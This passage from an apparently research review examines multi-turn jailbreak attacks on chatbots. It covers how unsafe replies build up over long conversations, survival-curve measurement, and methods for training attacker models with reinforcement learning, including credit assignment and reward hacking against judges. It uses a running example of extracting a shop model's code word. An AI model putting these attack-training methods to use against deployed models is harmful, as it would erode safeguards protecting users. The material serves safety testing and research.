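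Milder messages did not bring safer replies, as would be expected if each reply depended only on the message just before it. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the history matters. Earlier requests and concessions remain in the conversation, and a model that has started complying tends to keep doing so. In the shop example, once the model has revealed the first four letters of "marigold", the customer only has to ask it to continue.

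But that example also shows a weakness in the evidence. "Go on" is harmless by itself, but in this conversation it is an attack. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the classifier measures how harmful a message looks, not how well it works. The user may have become more effective while sounding more innocent. The judge may also have affected the results, because a hostile history could make a borderline reply look worse than it is. They did an initial check by scoring replies with and without the earlier conversation, but left other classifiers and human reviewers to future work.

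Other research supports the idea that a model's own earlier replies influence its later ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) models real conversations in which people and chatbots reinforced false beliefs, and it found that the chatbot's influence on its own later messages was the dominant one. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), nine chatbots talked to simulated users with mental-health vulnerabilities. Risk typically built up over several turns, and experiments around selected turns showed that the content of both sides' messages affected it. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) found that a model that has answered one harmful question may also answer follow-up questions.

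None of these studies involves an attacker that persists for 50 turns. But they make it plausible that one unsafe reply raises the chance of another. If so, recovering from a mistake is a separate ability from avoiding one.

### What persistence achieves without any strategy

A long conversation also gives the attacker more chances, which add up just as separate attempts do, even if the conversation has no effect on the target at all. Suppose the shop's model has a 3% chance of revealing the code word on every turn, regardless of what came before. For a chance *p* per turn, the probability of at least one leak in *n* turns is

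$$P(\text{at least one leak}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 3%, the chance of at least one success is 14% by turn 5, 26% by turn 10 and 78% by turn 50. The customer could reach that 78% by sending the same message 50 times.

The formula assumes that turns are independent, which real ones aren't. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety training that shares its name with the attacker described earlier, gives an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption. The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the chances on each turn. Over five turns at 3%, that limit is 15%, very close to the formula's result. Over 50 turns it is 150%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. The limit shows only that small risks could accumulate, but the paper treats it as evidence that they do.

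Salmani and Lewis found that 3% of replies were unsafe at the first position and 56% to 85% at the 51st. Simple persistence can't account for this increase, because if the chance of failure had stayed constant, the rate at the 51st position would also have been 3%.

A second possibility is that the chance of a first failure is the same at every turn and a model never recovers once it fails. At 3% per turn, 79% of conversations would have gone wrong by the 51st reply, which is within the measured range, but only 17% would have gone wrong by the sixth, compared with a measured 39% to 62%. At 10% per turn, 47% would have gone wrong by the sixth reply, which is within the measured range, but fewer than 1% of replies would still be safe at the 51st, compared with a measured 15% to 44%.

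The models must therefore have been most likely to fail early on, have sometimes recovered after failing, or have been much less likely to fail in some conversations than in others. The published figures don't show when the model first failed in each conversation, which is needed to tell these explanations apart.

Conversations that include a harmful reply fairly often end with a harmless one. Feng and colleagues found that this happened in 37% of such conversations for Foot-in-the-Door on AdvBench, and in 16% for SEMA, which follows its seven-turn script to the end. Some of these targets may have returned to refusing, while others may have received a last message that asked for nothing harmful.

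### Spending the same calls on fresh conversations

More turns also give the attacker more tries, much like the larger budget in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, so a test of conversation length needs a control with the same number of calls to the target. One 50-turn conversation should be compared with 50 fresh one-turn conversations, and ten five-turn conversations would be a useful middle case. There is reason to credit the length only if the long conversation succeeds more often than the shorter ones.

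In *AutoAdv* (2025), the attacker succeeded 35% of the time with one turn and 86% with five. The paper attributes the increase to gradual steering and the erosion of the target's defences. But five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed at least once 88% of the time, so the extra attempts alone could explain the increase.

The calculation treats every goal as equally difficult, so the conversation may still have contributed something. If fresh tries always succeeded on 35% of the goals and never on the rest, five of them would still yield 35%, and a conversation that reached 86% would be a real improvement. The actual spread of difficulty is probably somewhere between these two cases. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that doubling the number of attempts from 10 to 20 gained very little against two of its four targets, as expected when only the difficult goals are left. Testers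 therefore have to run the fresh conversations rather than calculate their results.

Few studies isolate the effect of the number of turns, and those that come close involve short conversations. *Not All Turns Matter* gives its single-message baselines roughly as many target calls as its multi-turn attackers, but the baselines use different methods, so they differ in more than the number of turns. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison. It trained an attacker against a tool-using agent with either one turn or up to three, and gave the single-turn version a larger text allowance. Peak success on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with one turn and 77.4% with three. Both versions ended up writing messages of around 70 tokens, and the paper concludes that one well-aimed instruction accounts for most of the attacker's success.

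*APort Vault* (2026) replayed single-turn and multi-turn attacks on an AI agent that authorises payments. Attacks with forged receipts led to an unpermitted transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn cases and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn cases. For false claims of authority, the counts were 5 of 18,885 and 13 of 17,666, and for the other techniques, the single-turn and multi-turn results hardly differed. Nearly all of the benefit of longer conversations came from forged receipts, so an overall figure would have wrongly suggested that longer conversations help attackers in general.

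The control suits an attacker who can start again at will, as most chatbot users can. It is less suitable for a con artist who writes every day to an agent that remembers them. That attacker can't start 50 fresh conversations, so the relevant success rate is that of the long one. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends that testers settle this in advance by specifying how many attempts their assumed attacker would get.

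### Measuring when a target fails

A final success rate treats a target that fails on the first turn the same as one that first fails on the fiftieth. The average number of tries before success reflects this difference but leaves out every target that never failed, so an attacker that succeeds on only a few easy tasks can look fast. *SIR* (2026), for instance, compares two attackers on computer-using agents by the average number of tries to the first success, counting only the tasks that each attacker eventually breached. The paper notes that this biases the comparison in favour of the rival method.

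Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they solve it with survival curves. Applied to conversations, the curve *S(t)* shows the share that have not yet failed after turn *t*. The usual way to calculate it is the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations still running without a failure just before turn *i*, and *d* is the number that fail on that turn. Suppose ten customers try to get a shop's code word within five turns, and a conversation fails if the customer gets it. Two customers get it on turn 2, three give up after turn 3, and one of the remaining five gets it on turn 4. The estimated survival is 8/10 × 4/5, or 64%. Counting the seven customers who never got the code word would give 70%, but that assumes the three who left early would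 not have got it if they had continued.

The method assumes that conversations abandoned early are otherwise like those that continue. An attacker that quits when it is doing badly breaks this assumption, because it abandons the conversations in which the target was resisting.

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such curves to compare image-and-text models before and after safety training, over ten turns. Before safety training, the curves fall quickly, and on some test sets fewer than half of the conversations survive. Training delays failures to later turns or prevents them. However, the test dialogues open safely and introduce the risk at varying points, so the timing of a failure partly depends on where the script places the dangerous request.

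*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) plots attack success against the number of plans tried instead of the number of turns. The attacker tries up to ten plans per goal, each with up to ten turns, so the curves show the value of starting over rather than the effect of a longer conversation. The paper summarises each curve by adding up the cumulative share of goals achieved after each plan. If two attackers both end on 60%, one that gets there with its first plan scores 6.0, and one that achieves no goals until its tenth scores 0.6.

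The same data give the hazard, which is the chance that the target fails on a particular turn if it hasn't failed earlier. The hazard can distinguish persistence, where the target merely faces repeated tries and the hazard stays level, from erosion, where the conversation wears the target down and the hazard rises. *TAF-MED* (2026) reports what amounts to a hazard for medical conversations: the chance of an unsafe second reply after a safe first one, and of an unsafe third after two safe ones. It also records how often models return to safety, but three turns are too few to show much of a trend.

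A falling hazard is harder to interpret. The plateau in *MUSE* means that the hazard drops almost to zero after five turns, but the targets may not have grown more resistant. Attackers achieve the easy goals first, so mostly difficult ones remain in later turns. Talokar and colleagues face a similar problem when they compare attacks in different languages, so they give each goal its own baseline hazard, and a difficult goal is compared only with itself.

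## Why is it hard to train an attacker for long conversations by reinforcement learning?

The simulated user in Salmani and Lewis's test had no training as an attacker, yet the targets' replies became much less safe over the conversation. A trained attacker might make replies even less safe in a conversation of that length, but researchers usually train attackers on conversations of about five turns. Some of the problems with training on longer conversations already appear at about five turns, while others are predictions based on how the training methods work.

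The main example is DialTree, the attacker described earlier. Guo and colleagues trained it on 500 harmful goals against a 1-billion-parameter target, with up to five turns per conversation and four candidate messages per turn. Its success rate averaged 81.5% over twelve targets, 44.2 percentage points higher than X-Teaming, the best earlier attacker in the comparison. Before reinforcement learning, when the same model had only been fine-tuned on example conversations, it averaged about 37%, so more than half of its success came from reinforcement learning.

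### Too many possible conversations

An attacker learns only from the messages it tries. If it chooses among four messages at each turn, there are 4^5 (1,024) possible five-turn conversations and 4^50 (about 10^30) possible fifty-turn conversations. The real numbers are higher, because an attacker could write far more than four messages at each turn and a target can answer the same message in different ways.

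Ordinary GRPO samples each conversation separately from beginning to end. Two attempts usually differ from the first message onwards, so it is hard to tell which message mattered. DialTree instead builds a tree of conversations in which several branches share the same history and then split, so training can compare different messages sent in the same situation. After each turn, it removes branches in which the attacker's output is malformed or off topic. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random.

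This limit stops the work from growing exponentially. The attacker writes at most 128 candidate messages per turn, for a total of 340 over five turns, compared with 1,364 for the full tree. Over fifty turns, the total would be about 6,100. That is a manageable amount of computation, but the search would cover only a tiny part of the possible conversations, and many of the 32 conversations kept would share the same few openings and differ only in their later turns.

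Guo and colleagues tested the tree in a smaller version of DialTree, with two candidate messages per turn and 200 training goals. It averaged 76.2% across three targets, compared with 66.3% for ordinary GRPO with the same format and topic filters. Without the filters, the tree averaged only 51.2%, so wider exploration evidently helps only if the system discards the bad branches.

An attacker can also search more efficiently by learning from each reply. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* compared a model that revised its attack after seeing each result with the same model making independent attempts. The revised attacks succeeded more often for the same number of calls to the target, and the difference was greatest when the model was allowed many calls. This is only indirect evidence about long conversations, because the model had no special training as an attacker and was refining a single attack rather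 than continuing a dialogue.

### Planning the whole attack in advance

Feng and colleagues narrowed the search by having SEMA write its whole script in advance. During training, SEMA can write many complete scripts in one batch, and the system then runs them against the target to score them. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, has to wait for each reply before writing its next message. Ordinary GRPO also works with little modification because a script is a single output.

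The disadvantage is that a script can't respond to surprises. On AdvBench, SEMA slightly outperformed its adaptive successor, SEMA-Auto, against the Llama model both had trained against, with success rates of 79.0% and 77.5%. On targets new to both, Feng and colleagues found that SEMA trailed by about 5 to 21 percentage points. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern comparing SEMA with their own adaptive attacker. Both succeeded about 71% of the time against the training target, but on four other models the adaptive attacker averaged 57.2% and SEMA 43.9%.

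A likely explanation is that a script can fit the training target's usual replies. If the shop's model nearly always answers a question about vouchers by mentioning its promotions, the next message can safely refer to them. A different model might ask for an order number, and the script's next message would still refer to promotions that the model never mentioned.

Scripts can also waste turns. SEMA used all seven turns in these tests, whereas SEMA-Auto averaged 2.7 on AdvBench because it could stop after a success. An attacker that scripts fifty turns in advance would have to anticipate 49 replies, so the disadvantage of not seeing them would probably be much larger, though nobody seems to have measured it.

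### Rewards that come late and rarely

DialTree gives each conversation a single all-or-nothing reward, and every message in it receives the same advantage. If only one message caused the attack to succeed, four others get the same credit in a five-turn conversation, and 49 others do in a fifty-turn one. The next section covers several methods researchers have developed to divide the credit more precisely.

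Rewards can also be too rare, since GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. With 32 attempts per goal and a 10% chance of success on each, about 3% of groups would fail entirely, but with a 1% chance, about 72% would. Longer conversations don't necessarily make success rarer, because if any harmful reply counts, the target has more chances to give one. Extra turns don't add chances in this way when only the last reply counts, as in SEMA.

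DialTree makes early success more likely by fine-tuning the attacker on example conversations and using a small, fairly weak target. Another solution is to reward partial progress. SEMA's reward can take any value from 0 to 1. For jailbreaks, *GPT-Red* uses rubrics that measure how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. In the shop, such a reward would give the attacker some credit for obtaining the first four letters of "marigold".

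When Guo and colleagues varied the maximum number of turns from one to seven, DialTree's success rate rose up to five turns and fell slightly at seven. They suspect that the reward had become too sparse and delayed. SEMA did best with seven turns and worse with ten, but Feng and colleagues suspect this was instead because their 3-billion-parameter attacker was too weak to write good ten-message scripts.

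Neither group tested its explanation, and the decline at seven turns may be partly chance. When Guo and colleagues trained DialTree with five random seeds, its success rates on five commercial models had standard deviations of 3 to 11 percentage points. So it is uncertain whether training gets worse beyond five or seven turns, and even less certain that delayed rewards are the reason.

### A judge the attacker can exploit

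Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a reward, including messages that earn it only because the judge made a mistake. This is called reward hacking. Suppose the shop's judge only searches each reply for "marigold". The attacker could send a list of flowers that includes the word and ask the model to alphabetize it. The reply would then contain "marigold", and the attacker would get the full reward even though it had learned nothing.

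During training, DialTree uses a small classifier called HarmAug-Guard as its judge. Guo and colleagues chose it because it is fast and misses little harmful content. On one benchmark, it caught 98% of harmful prompts but also flagged 27% of harmless ones. Its error rate may be different during training because it then scores the target's replies along with the attacker's messages.

Extra turns give the judge more chances to make a mistake, just as extra tries do in testing, and a single wrongly flagged reply earns the attacker the full reward. An attacker that learned which messages cause these errors would earn it even more often.

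There is good evidence that DialTree learned more than how to exploit its judge's mistakes. Guo and colleagues measured its success with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training, and counted only replies with the highest score on a five-point scale as successes. Three of the researchers also rated 132 exchanges, and their agreement with GPT-4o had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Guo and colleagues still list reward hacking as a limitation and suggest using several reward models or human checks.

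A more varied reward may make reward hacking harder. Padmakumar and colleagues first trained separate attackers on single goals, each judged by one automatic detector. One detector looked for terminal control codes in the target's reply and gave full credit even for a code that only highlights text. These attackers typically produced simpler attacks and more reward hacking. They then trained one attacker on fifteen goals at once, with a language model judging each goal by its own rubric, and found no significant examples of reward hacking. They changed the goals, the instructions and the judge together, so it's unclear which change helped most. The attacks were also single messages, which give an attacker less room to influence the judge than a long conversation does.

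OpenAI's researchers added explicit filters for jailbreaks. Their system rejects an attack that already contains the forbidden content and only asks the target to transform it, for example by translating it. This filter would catch the customer with the list of flowers. The system also rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. Filters like these work only against tricks that someone has thought of, so researchers still need to read some of the successful attacks.

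### Drifting away from the goal

Feng and colleagues chose scripts partly because of intent drift, in which the attacker ends up on a harmless subject such as the shop's promotions. They expect drift to be worse when each message depends on the last reply, because a harmless deflection early on can influence everything after it.

SEMA's reward discourages drift by checking whether the final reply answers the original request:

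$$R = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{alignment} \times (\text{risk} + \text{detail})$$

All three scores run from 0 to 1. Alignment measures how well the reply matches the original goal, risk how harmful it is, and detail how specific it is. Because alignment multiplies each of the other two scores, a reply unrelated to the goal gets a reward of 0. In the shop, a long explanation of promotions might score 0.9 for detail but 0 for alignment, for a reward of 0. A reply with seven of the code word's eight letters might score 0.9 for alignment, 0.8 for risk and 0.7 for detail, for a reward of 0.675.

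When Feng and colleagues removed the alignment score, average success on AdvBench fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. They then rewarded the attacker whenever the target didn't refuse. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms, so the targets never refused but no attack succeeded.

DialTree deals with drift during the conversation by removing branches whose latest message has moved too far from the goal. A classifier estimates whether the message follows from the goal, contradicts it or is neutral towards it, and DialTree removes the branch only if the estimated chance of a contradiction is above 10%. A message can therefore be largely unrelated to the goal and still pass. Even so, without this filter the average success rate on three targets was about seven percentage points lower.

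A much stricter filter might do harm, because multi-turn attacks often depend on an indirect approach. A question about lost vouchers looks irrelevant to the code word until a later message uses the answer. In a fifty-turn conversation, an attacker might reasonably spend ten turns on such preparation, and a filter that looks at one message at a time couldn't distinguish this from drift. SEMA's reward allows any route to the intended goal, but it gives no warning when a conversation goes off course on turn ten.

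Feng and colleagues used planning to prepare an adaptive attacker, SEMA-Auto, for reinforcement learning. Their untrained model tended to drift off the subject when it read the target's replies, so they had it write complete scripts first and ran these against the target. They then cut each conversation off at the first success, presented it as if the attacker had been responding turn by turn, and fine-tuned SEMA-Auto on the result. This gave the attacker examples of how to stay on the subject before reinforcement learning began.

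### Losing skills during training

At each turn, DialTree's attacker has to put one marker before its private reasoning and another before its message to the target. It did this almost without fail after fine-tuning, but often broke the format during reinforcement learning. The share of outputs without usable reasoning or a usable message rose from near zero to over 70%.

Guo and colleagues think this happened because training makes every token in a conversation with a negative advantage less likely, including format markers that were correct. About 60% of conversations had a negative advantage early in training, so training discouraged the markers more often than it encouraged them.

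One solution, called adaptive masking, is to leave the markers out of the update when a conversation has a negative advantage and include them when it has a positive one. The rest of the attack receives the normal update in both cases. Without masking, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell almost to zero. Leaving the markers out of every update only delayed the collapse to about step 60. With adaptive masking, fewer than half of conversations contained a malformed turn for most of training, and the reward kept rising.

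Even the improved version discards many attempts, and small error rates matter more in longer conversations. In a hypothetical case where each turn had an independent 5% chance of being malformed, 77% of five-turn conversations would be free of errors, but only 8% of fifty-turn ones would be. A system could reduce this loss by asking the attacker to rewrite malformed turns.

SEMA-Auto also had trouble deciding whether to stop. Before each message after the first, the attacker must judge whether the target's last reply has already achieved the goal. Feng and colleagues found that within one or two updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker was making the same decision every time, regardless of the reply, and it never recovered. In two runs that differed only in random seed, one attacker always stopped after its first message, and the other always continued until it ran out of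 turns.

Changing the reward mostly didn't help, because a reward can only affect decisions that the attacker makes. An attacker that never chooses to stop can't be rewarded for stopping at the right moment. Feng and colleagues therefore used supervised learning alongside reinforcement learning to teach the attacker when to stop. After each reply, a score determines whether the attacker should have stopped, and training corrects the decision directly. On a test where always giving the same answer scores 50%, this raised the attacker's accuracy from about 60% to as much as 92%. Its attacks also succeeded more often.

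Training can also make a model lose some of its more general abilities. To prevent this, OpenAI's researchers mixed ordinary tasks, such as following instructions, into GPT-Red's training. In a separate experiment, they trained an attacker and a defender against each other and found that later versions of the attacker were nearly always better than earlier ones, even against old versions of the defender. This suggests that an attacker can learn new attacks without losing the old ones.

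### Settling on a few tactics

If the story about a lost voucher works slightly more often than the others, training makes the attacker use it more. The attacker then tries the alternatives less often, so training has fewer chances to reinforce the ones that work. This may raise the success rate, but a developer who wants to know a model's weaknesses learns about only one of them.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes how earlier trained attackers repeated almost the same successful attack. Beutel and colleagues first tried to fix this by having a language model generate many different goals, each with its own test of success. The attacks became more varied by the usual measures, but the attacker still relied on a fairly small set of tactics.

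They therefore let the attacker make a series of attempts at each goal while seeing its earlier ones, and rewarded it for attacks that succeeded and differed from those attempts. They measured difference mainly by style and tactics, so the attacker gets little reward for rewording an old attack. "Multi-step" in the title refers to this series of attempts, not to the turns of a conversation.

Later results with diversity rewards are mixed. Padmakumar and colleagues found that such a reward sometimes made the attacker both more varied and more successful on new goals. But the reward also made training less stable, and some runs collapsed into very poor attackers. Without the reward, their best trained attackers were slightly less varied than the original model, though the more successful trained attackers also tended to be more varied.

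DialTree has no explicit reward for variety, but its tree of candidate messages makes the training conversations more varied. Guo and colleagues measured how much the wording of these conversations overlapped. The overlap fell from 0.554 with one candidate message per turn to 0.160 with four, then rose to 0.269 with eight, because many of the extra messages were similar. As Beutel and colleagues noticed, two conversations can use different words for the same tactic, so low overlap in wording doesn't guarantee varied tactics. Guo and colleagues also read the conversations and found ten types of strategy, several of which were absent from the fine-tuning examples.

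OpenAI's researchers found that the variety of attacks also depends on the defenders used in training. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, each robust to different attacks, it had to look for each one's weakness. They trained one attacker against nine fixed models and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed there, so the attacker must have learned different attacks for different models.

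Developers could also train several attackers. Feng and colleagues noticed that separate SEMA training runs could produce different strategies, even with the same starting model and target. Running all the attackers would take more compute, but this approach wouldn't require a diversity reward.

### Learning the weaknesses of one target

An attacker trained against one model may learn little that works on another. Park and colleagues trained theirs against Llama 3.1 8B. It succeeded on 70% to 73% of goals against that model, depending on the test set, but on 1% to 4% against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The attacker had one conversation per goal, and success was judged only on the last reply.

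After training against GPT-OSS-20B instead, the attacker had an average success rate of 88% to 96% against that model, depending on the training settings, and 96% to 99% against the other models. The attacker had three conversations per goal, and a success in any reply counted, so these rates exaggerate the improvement. They still show that the attacker could learn to beat the harder target and that what it learned also worked on easier ones.

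DialTree seems to contradict this. It trained against a much smaller model and still succeeded on 53.5% of goals against GPT-OSS-20B and 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since DialTree's conversations could succeed at any turn. Results against GPT-OSS-20B also seem to depend heavily on the setup. SEMA succeeded on 39.0% of HarmBench requests against this model in Feng and colleagues' own test, but on none when Park and colleagues reran it. Both tests counted only the last reply and used the same classifier. The gap may come from the attacker's base model or the target's settings, and it makes any single transfer figure hard to rely on.

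Results on newer targets give clearer evidence that an attacker's success depends on the model it trained against. SEMA-Auto succeeded far more often on GPT-5.4 after training against that model than after training against a small Llama model. But training against a strong target doesn't always work. TRACE reached only 3.8% on HarmBench after training against GPT-6 Astra.

An attacker trained against a weak target is rewarded often but may learn attacks that work only on weak models, while one trained against a strong target may succeed too rarely to learn the more useful attacks. One way around this is to let the target improve during training, so that the attacker faces a gradually harder task. OpenAI's researchers do this with a group of targets. When they trained only the attacker, it became good against the target it had practised on but worse against others.

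### Training beyond ten turns

No published attacker seems to have been trained on conversations much longer than ten turns. DialTree went up to seven turns and SEMA up to ten, both in side experiments. Park and colleagues used five and say longer conversations remain an open question. Some of GPT-Red's training involved steering a conversation over "several turns", but OpenAI doesn't give a number.

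GPT-Red does learn from long sequences of other actions, in which it can write files, run code and test many versions of an attack before submitting one. OpenAI used about as much computation to train it as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. A developer with enough computing power can therefore overcome the problem of long sequences. However, GPT-Red can usually discard a failed test and edit its attack, whereas a clumsy message stays in a real conversation and may make the target more suspicious.

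Attackers settle on a few tactics and depend on their training target even when they send only one message, so length isn't responsible for every problem. The number of possible conversations certainly grows with length, and so does the number of messages that share a single reward. It's less certain that drift, forgotten skills and reward hacking would be much worse at fifty turns, because the experiments that measured them ran for ten turns or fewer.

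Successful training also tends to make conversations shorter. SEMA-Auto could use up to ten turns in testing, but half of its successful attacks took two or fewer. It used more turns against more resistant models, averaging 6.3 against Gemini 3.5 Flash. When Feng and colleagues raised the score that a reply needs to count as a success, the average length rose from about 1.0 turns to 2.5, which is still very short.

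DialTree likewise ends a branch as soon as the target gives a harmful reply. If the shop's model usually reveals the code word by turn three, an attacker training against it will almost never reach turn thirty, whatever the turn limit. To learn how to use a long conversation, the attacker would need either a target that resists for many turns but still fails often enough to provide a reward, or a goal that takes many turns to achieve.

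## How is credit for a success divided among the turns?

DialTree and SEMA both train with uniform credit, giving every turn in a conversation the same advantage. Other research groups have tried to work out which turns made an attack succeed and divide the credit accordingly.

### What uniform credit gets wrong

Suppose the attacker has four conversations with the shop's model, each three turns long. The judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the code word it reveals, and the last score in each conversation is the reward.

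| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Uniform credit for every turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | +1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The final scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. B's opening message obtained half of the code word, and the other openings obtained nothing. Training still makes B's opening less probable, by exactly as much as D's useless opening. In A, the first two messages get full credit whether or not they helped.

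Over many conversations, these errors partly cancel out. A pointless remark about the weather appears in both failures and successes, so its average credit ends up near zero, while a message that helps appears more often in successes. Uniform credit is therefore more noisy than wrong, and an attacker can learn from it given enough attempts. But the noise grows with the length of the conversation, because each message's credit also depends on every other message.

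### Counting only the replies that follow

A message can't have caused anything that happened before it. Park and colleagues use this fact in DC-GRPO, short for decomposed credit GRPO, which they published in July 2026. The judge scores every reply, and each message gets credit for the reply it received and the replies after it. The return from turn *t* of conversation *i* is the sum of those scores:

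$$R_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma R_{i,t+1}$$

The discount factor γ can make later replies count for less, but Park and colleagues set it to 1, so all replies count equally. The dynamic version of their method then compares each return with the returns of the other attempts from the same turn:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{R_{i,t} - \text{mean}(R_{1,t}, \dots, R_{G,t})}{\text{std}(R_{1,t}, \dots, R_{G,t})}$$

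In the shop example, the returns from the first turn are 1, 0.5, 1.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.56. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.45 for B's opening and −1.34 for D's. B's conversation did worse than average overall, so training still discourages its opening, but only a third as strongly as D's.

The static version splits the return into two parts and normalises each separately:

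$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_{i,t} - \text{mean}(r_t)}{\text{std}(r_t)} + \alpha \, \frac{R_{i,t+1} - \text{mean}(R_{t+1})}{\text{std}(R_{t+1})}$$

The first part is immediate credit and the second is future credit, with the weight α usually set to 1. On the last turn, only immediate credit remains. The two versions can disagree considerably about the same message:

| Conversation | Turn 1, dynamic | Turn 1, static | Turn 2, dynamic | Turn 2, static | Turn 3, both |
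|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.45 | 0.00 | +0.58 | +0.42 | +1 |
| B | −0.45 | +0.77 | −0.96 | −1.58 | −1 |
| C | +1.34 | +0.77 | +1.35 | +2.73 | +1 |
| D | −1.34 | −1.54 | −0.96 | −1.58 | −1 |

The static version encourages B's opening because it was the only one that scored immediately, and separate normalisation makes such a rare early score stand out. Whether the opening deserves encouragement depends on how often it leads to the whole code word, and four conversations are too few to tell.

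When only the last reply scores, the return is the same from every turn, so DC-GRPO gives exactly the same advantages as uniform credit. It also doesn't show whether A's first two messages contributed to the success or merely preceded it.

### Rewarding signs of progress

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TROJail* that intermediate harm scores often carry little information. In their successful attacks, the harmfulness of the replies jumped only at the last turn, but the replies' similarity in meaning to the original request rose gradually. Failed attacks did not show this gradual rise.

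Xiong and colleagues also inserted messages at six levels of harmfulness into existing conversations. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average final score, but very harmful ones lowered it to well below its starting point. They attribute the drop to the target's refusals.

They turned these two observations into rewards for each turn. One is the harm score of the reply, or zero if the target refuses. The other measures how close the reply comes to the subject of the goal:

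$$r_{\text{relevance}} = \frac{t}{T} \times \text{similarity}(\text{goal}, \text{reply}_t)$$

Here *t* is the turn and *T* the number of turns in the conversation. A reply with a similarity of 0.5 earns 0.2 on the second of five turns and 0.5 on the fifth, so the attacker gains most by approaching the goal steadily. TROJail adds the two rewards together as *h*, compares them with the average over all turns and attempts, and adds the result to uniform credit:

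$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \hat{A}_i + \lambda \sum_{s=t}^{T} \frac{h_{i,s} - \text{mean}(h)}{\text{std}(h)}$$

The weight λ sets how much the turn rewards count. In the shop example, with a weight of 0.2 and only the harm reward, B's opening gets −1.13 and D's gets −1.39. The two openings therefore receive different credit, though uniform credit still makes up most of each value.

The relevance reward is only a guess about what leads to success, and an attacker could exploit it. For example, a refusal that repeats the customer's question is similar to the goal, so it earns a reward because the formula makes no exception for refusals. The outcome part of the advantage limits this exploit, because an attacker that collects such rewards without ever obtaining the code word still scores badly on outcome.

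*Not All Turns Matter* found no strong increase in relevance over the course of successful attacks, and so questions whether relevance needs to rise at all. It compared the attacker's messages with the goal, whereas Xiong and colleagues compared the target's replies with the goal. Both findings could be right, since a customer's questions might stay equally indirect while the answers come closer to the code word.

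### Learning what a position is worth

Such rules are unnecessary if a model can learn to predict a conversation's outcome. *There are Levels to It* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2025) takes this approach, using hierarchical reinforcement learning to divide the attacker into two levels. The upper level reads the conversation and the goal, then chooses a guide, such as a persona or a line of questioning. The lower level sees the guide and the conversation but not the goal, and writes the message one token at a time. Each level has its own value model, a component that GRPO was designed to avoid.

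The upper level's value model estimates what a guide *g* is worth at a given point *s* in the conversation:

$$Q(s, g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{harm}(\text{reply}) - \text{harm}(\text{message}) + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

The first two terms reward a harmful reply to an innocent-looking message. The last term is the predicted value of the conversation after the reply, with γ set to 0.99.

Suppose the customer's first message reveals nothing but gets the shop's model talking about internal promotions. If the value model predicts 0.6 from that position, the message is worth 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59. If the prediction before the message was 0.2, the message's advantage is about +0.39. It gets this credit even if the customer's later messages ruin the attempt. B's opening could also get positive credit once the value model has learned that half of the code word usually leads to the rest.

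The method is only as good as its predictions, and the value model must be trained on successes before it can predict them. Belaire and colleagues limit the training required by placing a small prediction layer on top of the frozen language model that both levels share.

At the lower level, they estimate each token's contribution by hiding it and recalculating the reward. Because two tokens can conceal each other's effects, they also hide pairs, chosen from the few tokens to which the judge model pays most attention. The target's reply stays the same throughout, so the test measures how a token changes the judge's scores, and the target might have replied just as harmfully without it.

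In tests of up to five turns against Llama 3.1 8B, the full attacker succeeded on 75.2% of HarmBench goals. The rate fell to 47.0% when only the lower level was trained, to 40.7% when only the upper level was trained, and to 31.2% without an upper level. This supports having two levels but doesn't isolate the benefit of learned values, because removing the upper level also removes the choice of strategy. The target seems to have received only the latest message in these tests, since 75.2% is the full attacker's result in that setting. When the target received the whole conversation, as a real chatbot would, the full attacker succeeded on 62.5% of goals.

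### Taking a turn out

TRACE, the attacker from *Not All Turns Matter* (May 2026), tests directly whether a turn was needed. After a successful conversation, the system removes one earlier turn, including the target's reply, and puts a note in its place to mark the omission. It sends the attacker's last message again and scores the new reply. The raw credit for turn *t* is the drop in the score:

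$$c_t = \text{score}(\text{original last reply}) - \text{score}(\text{new last reply})$$

The system repeats this for every turn except the last. It then converts each drop to a standardised value *z*, by subtracting the mean drop and dividing by the standard deviation, and limits *z* to between −3 and 3. The weight for each earlier turn is

$$m_t = (1 - \lambda) + \lambda (T - 1) \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s<T} e^{z_s}}$$

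The last turn always has a weight of 1. Training multiplies the conversation's advantage by each turn's weight, so setting the mixing weight λ to 0 would give every turn equal credit.

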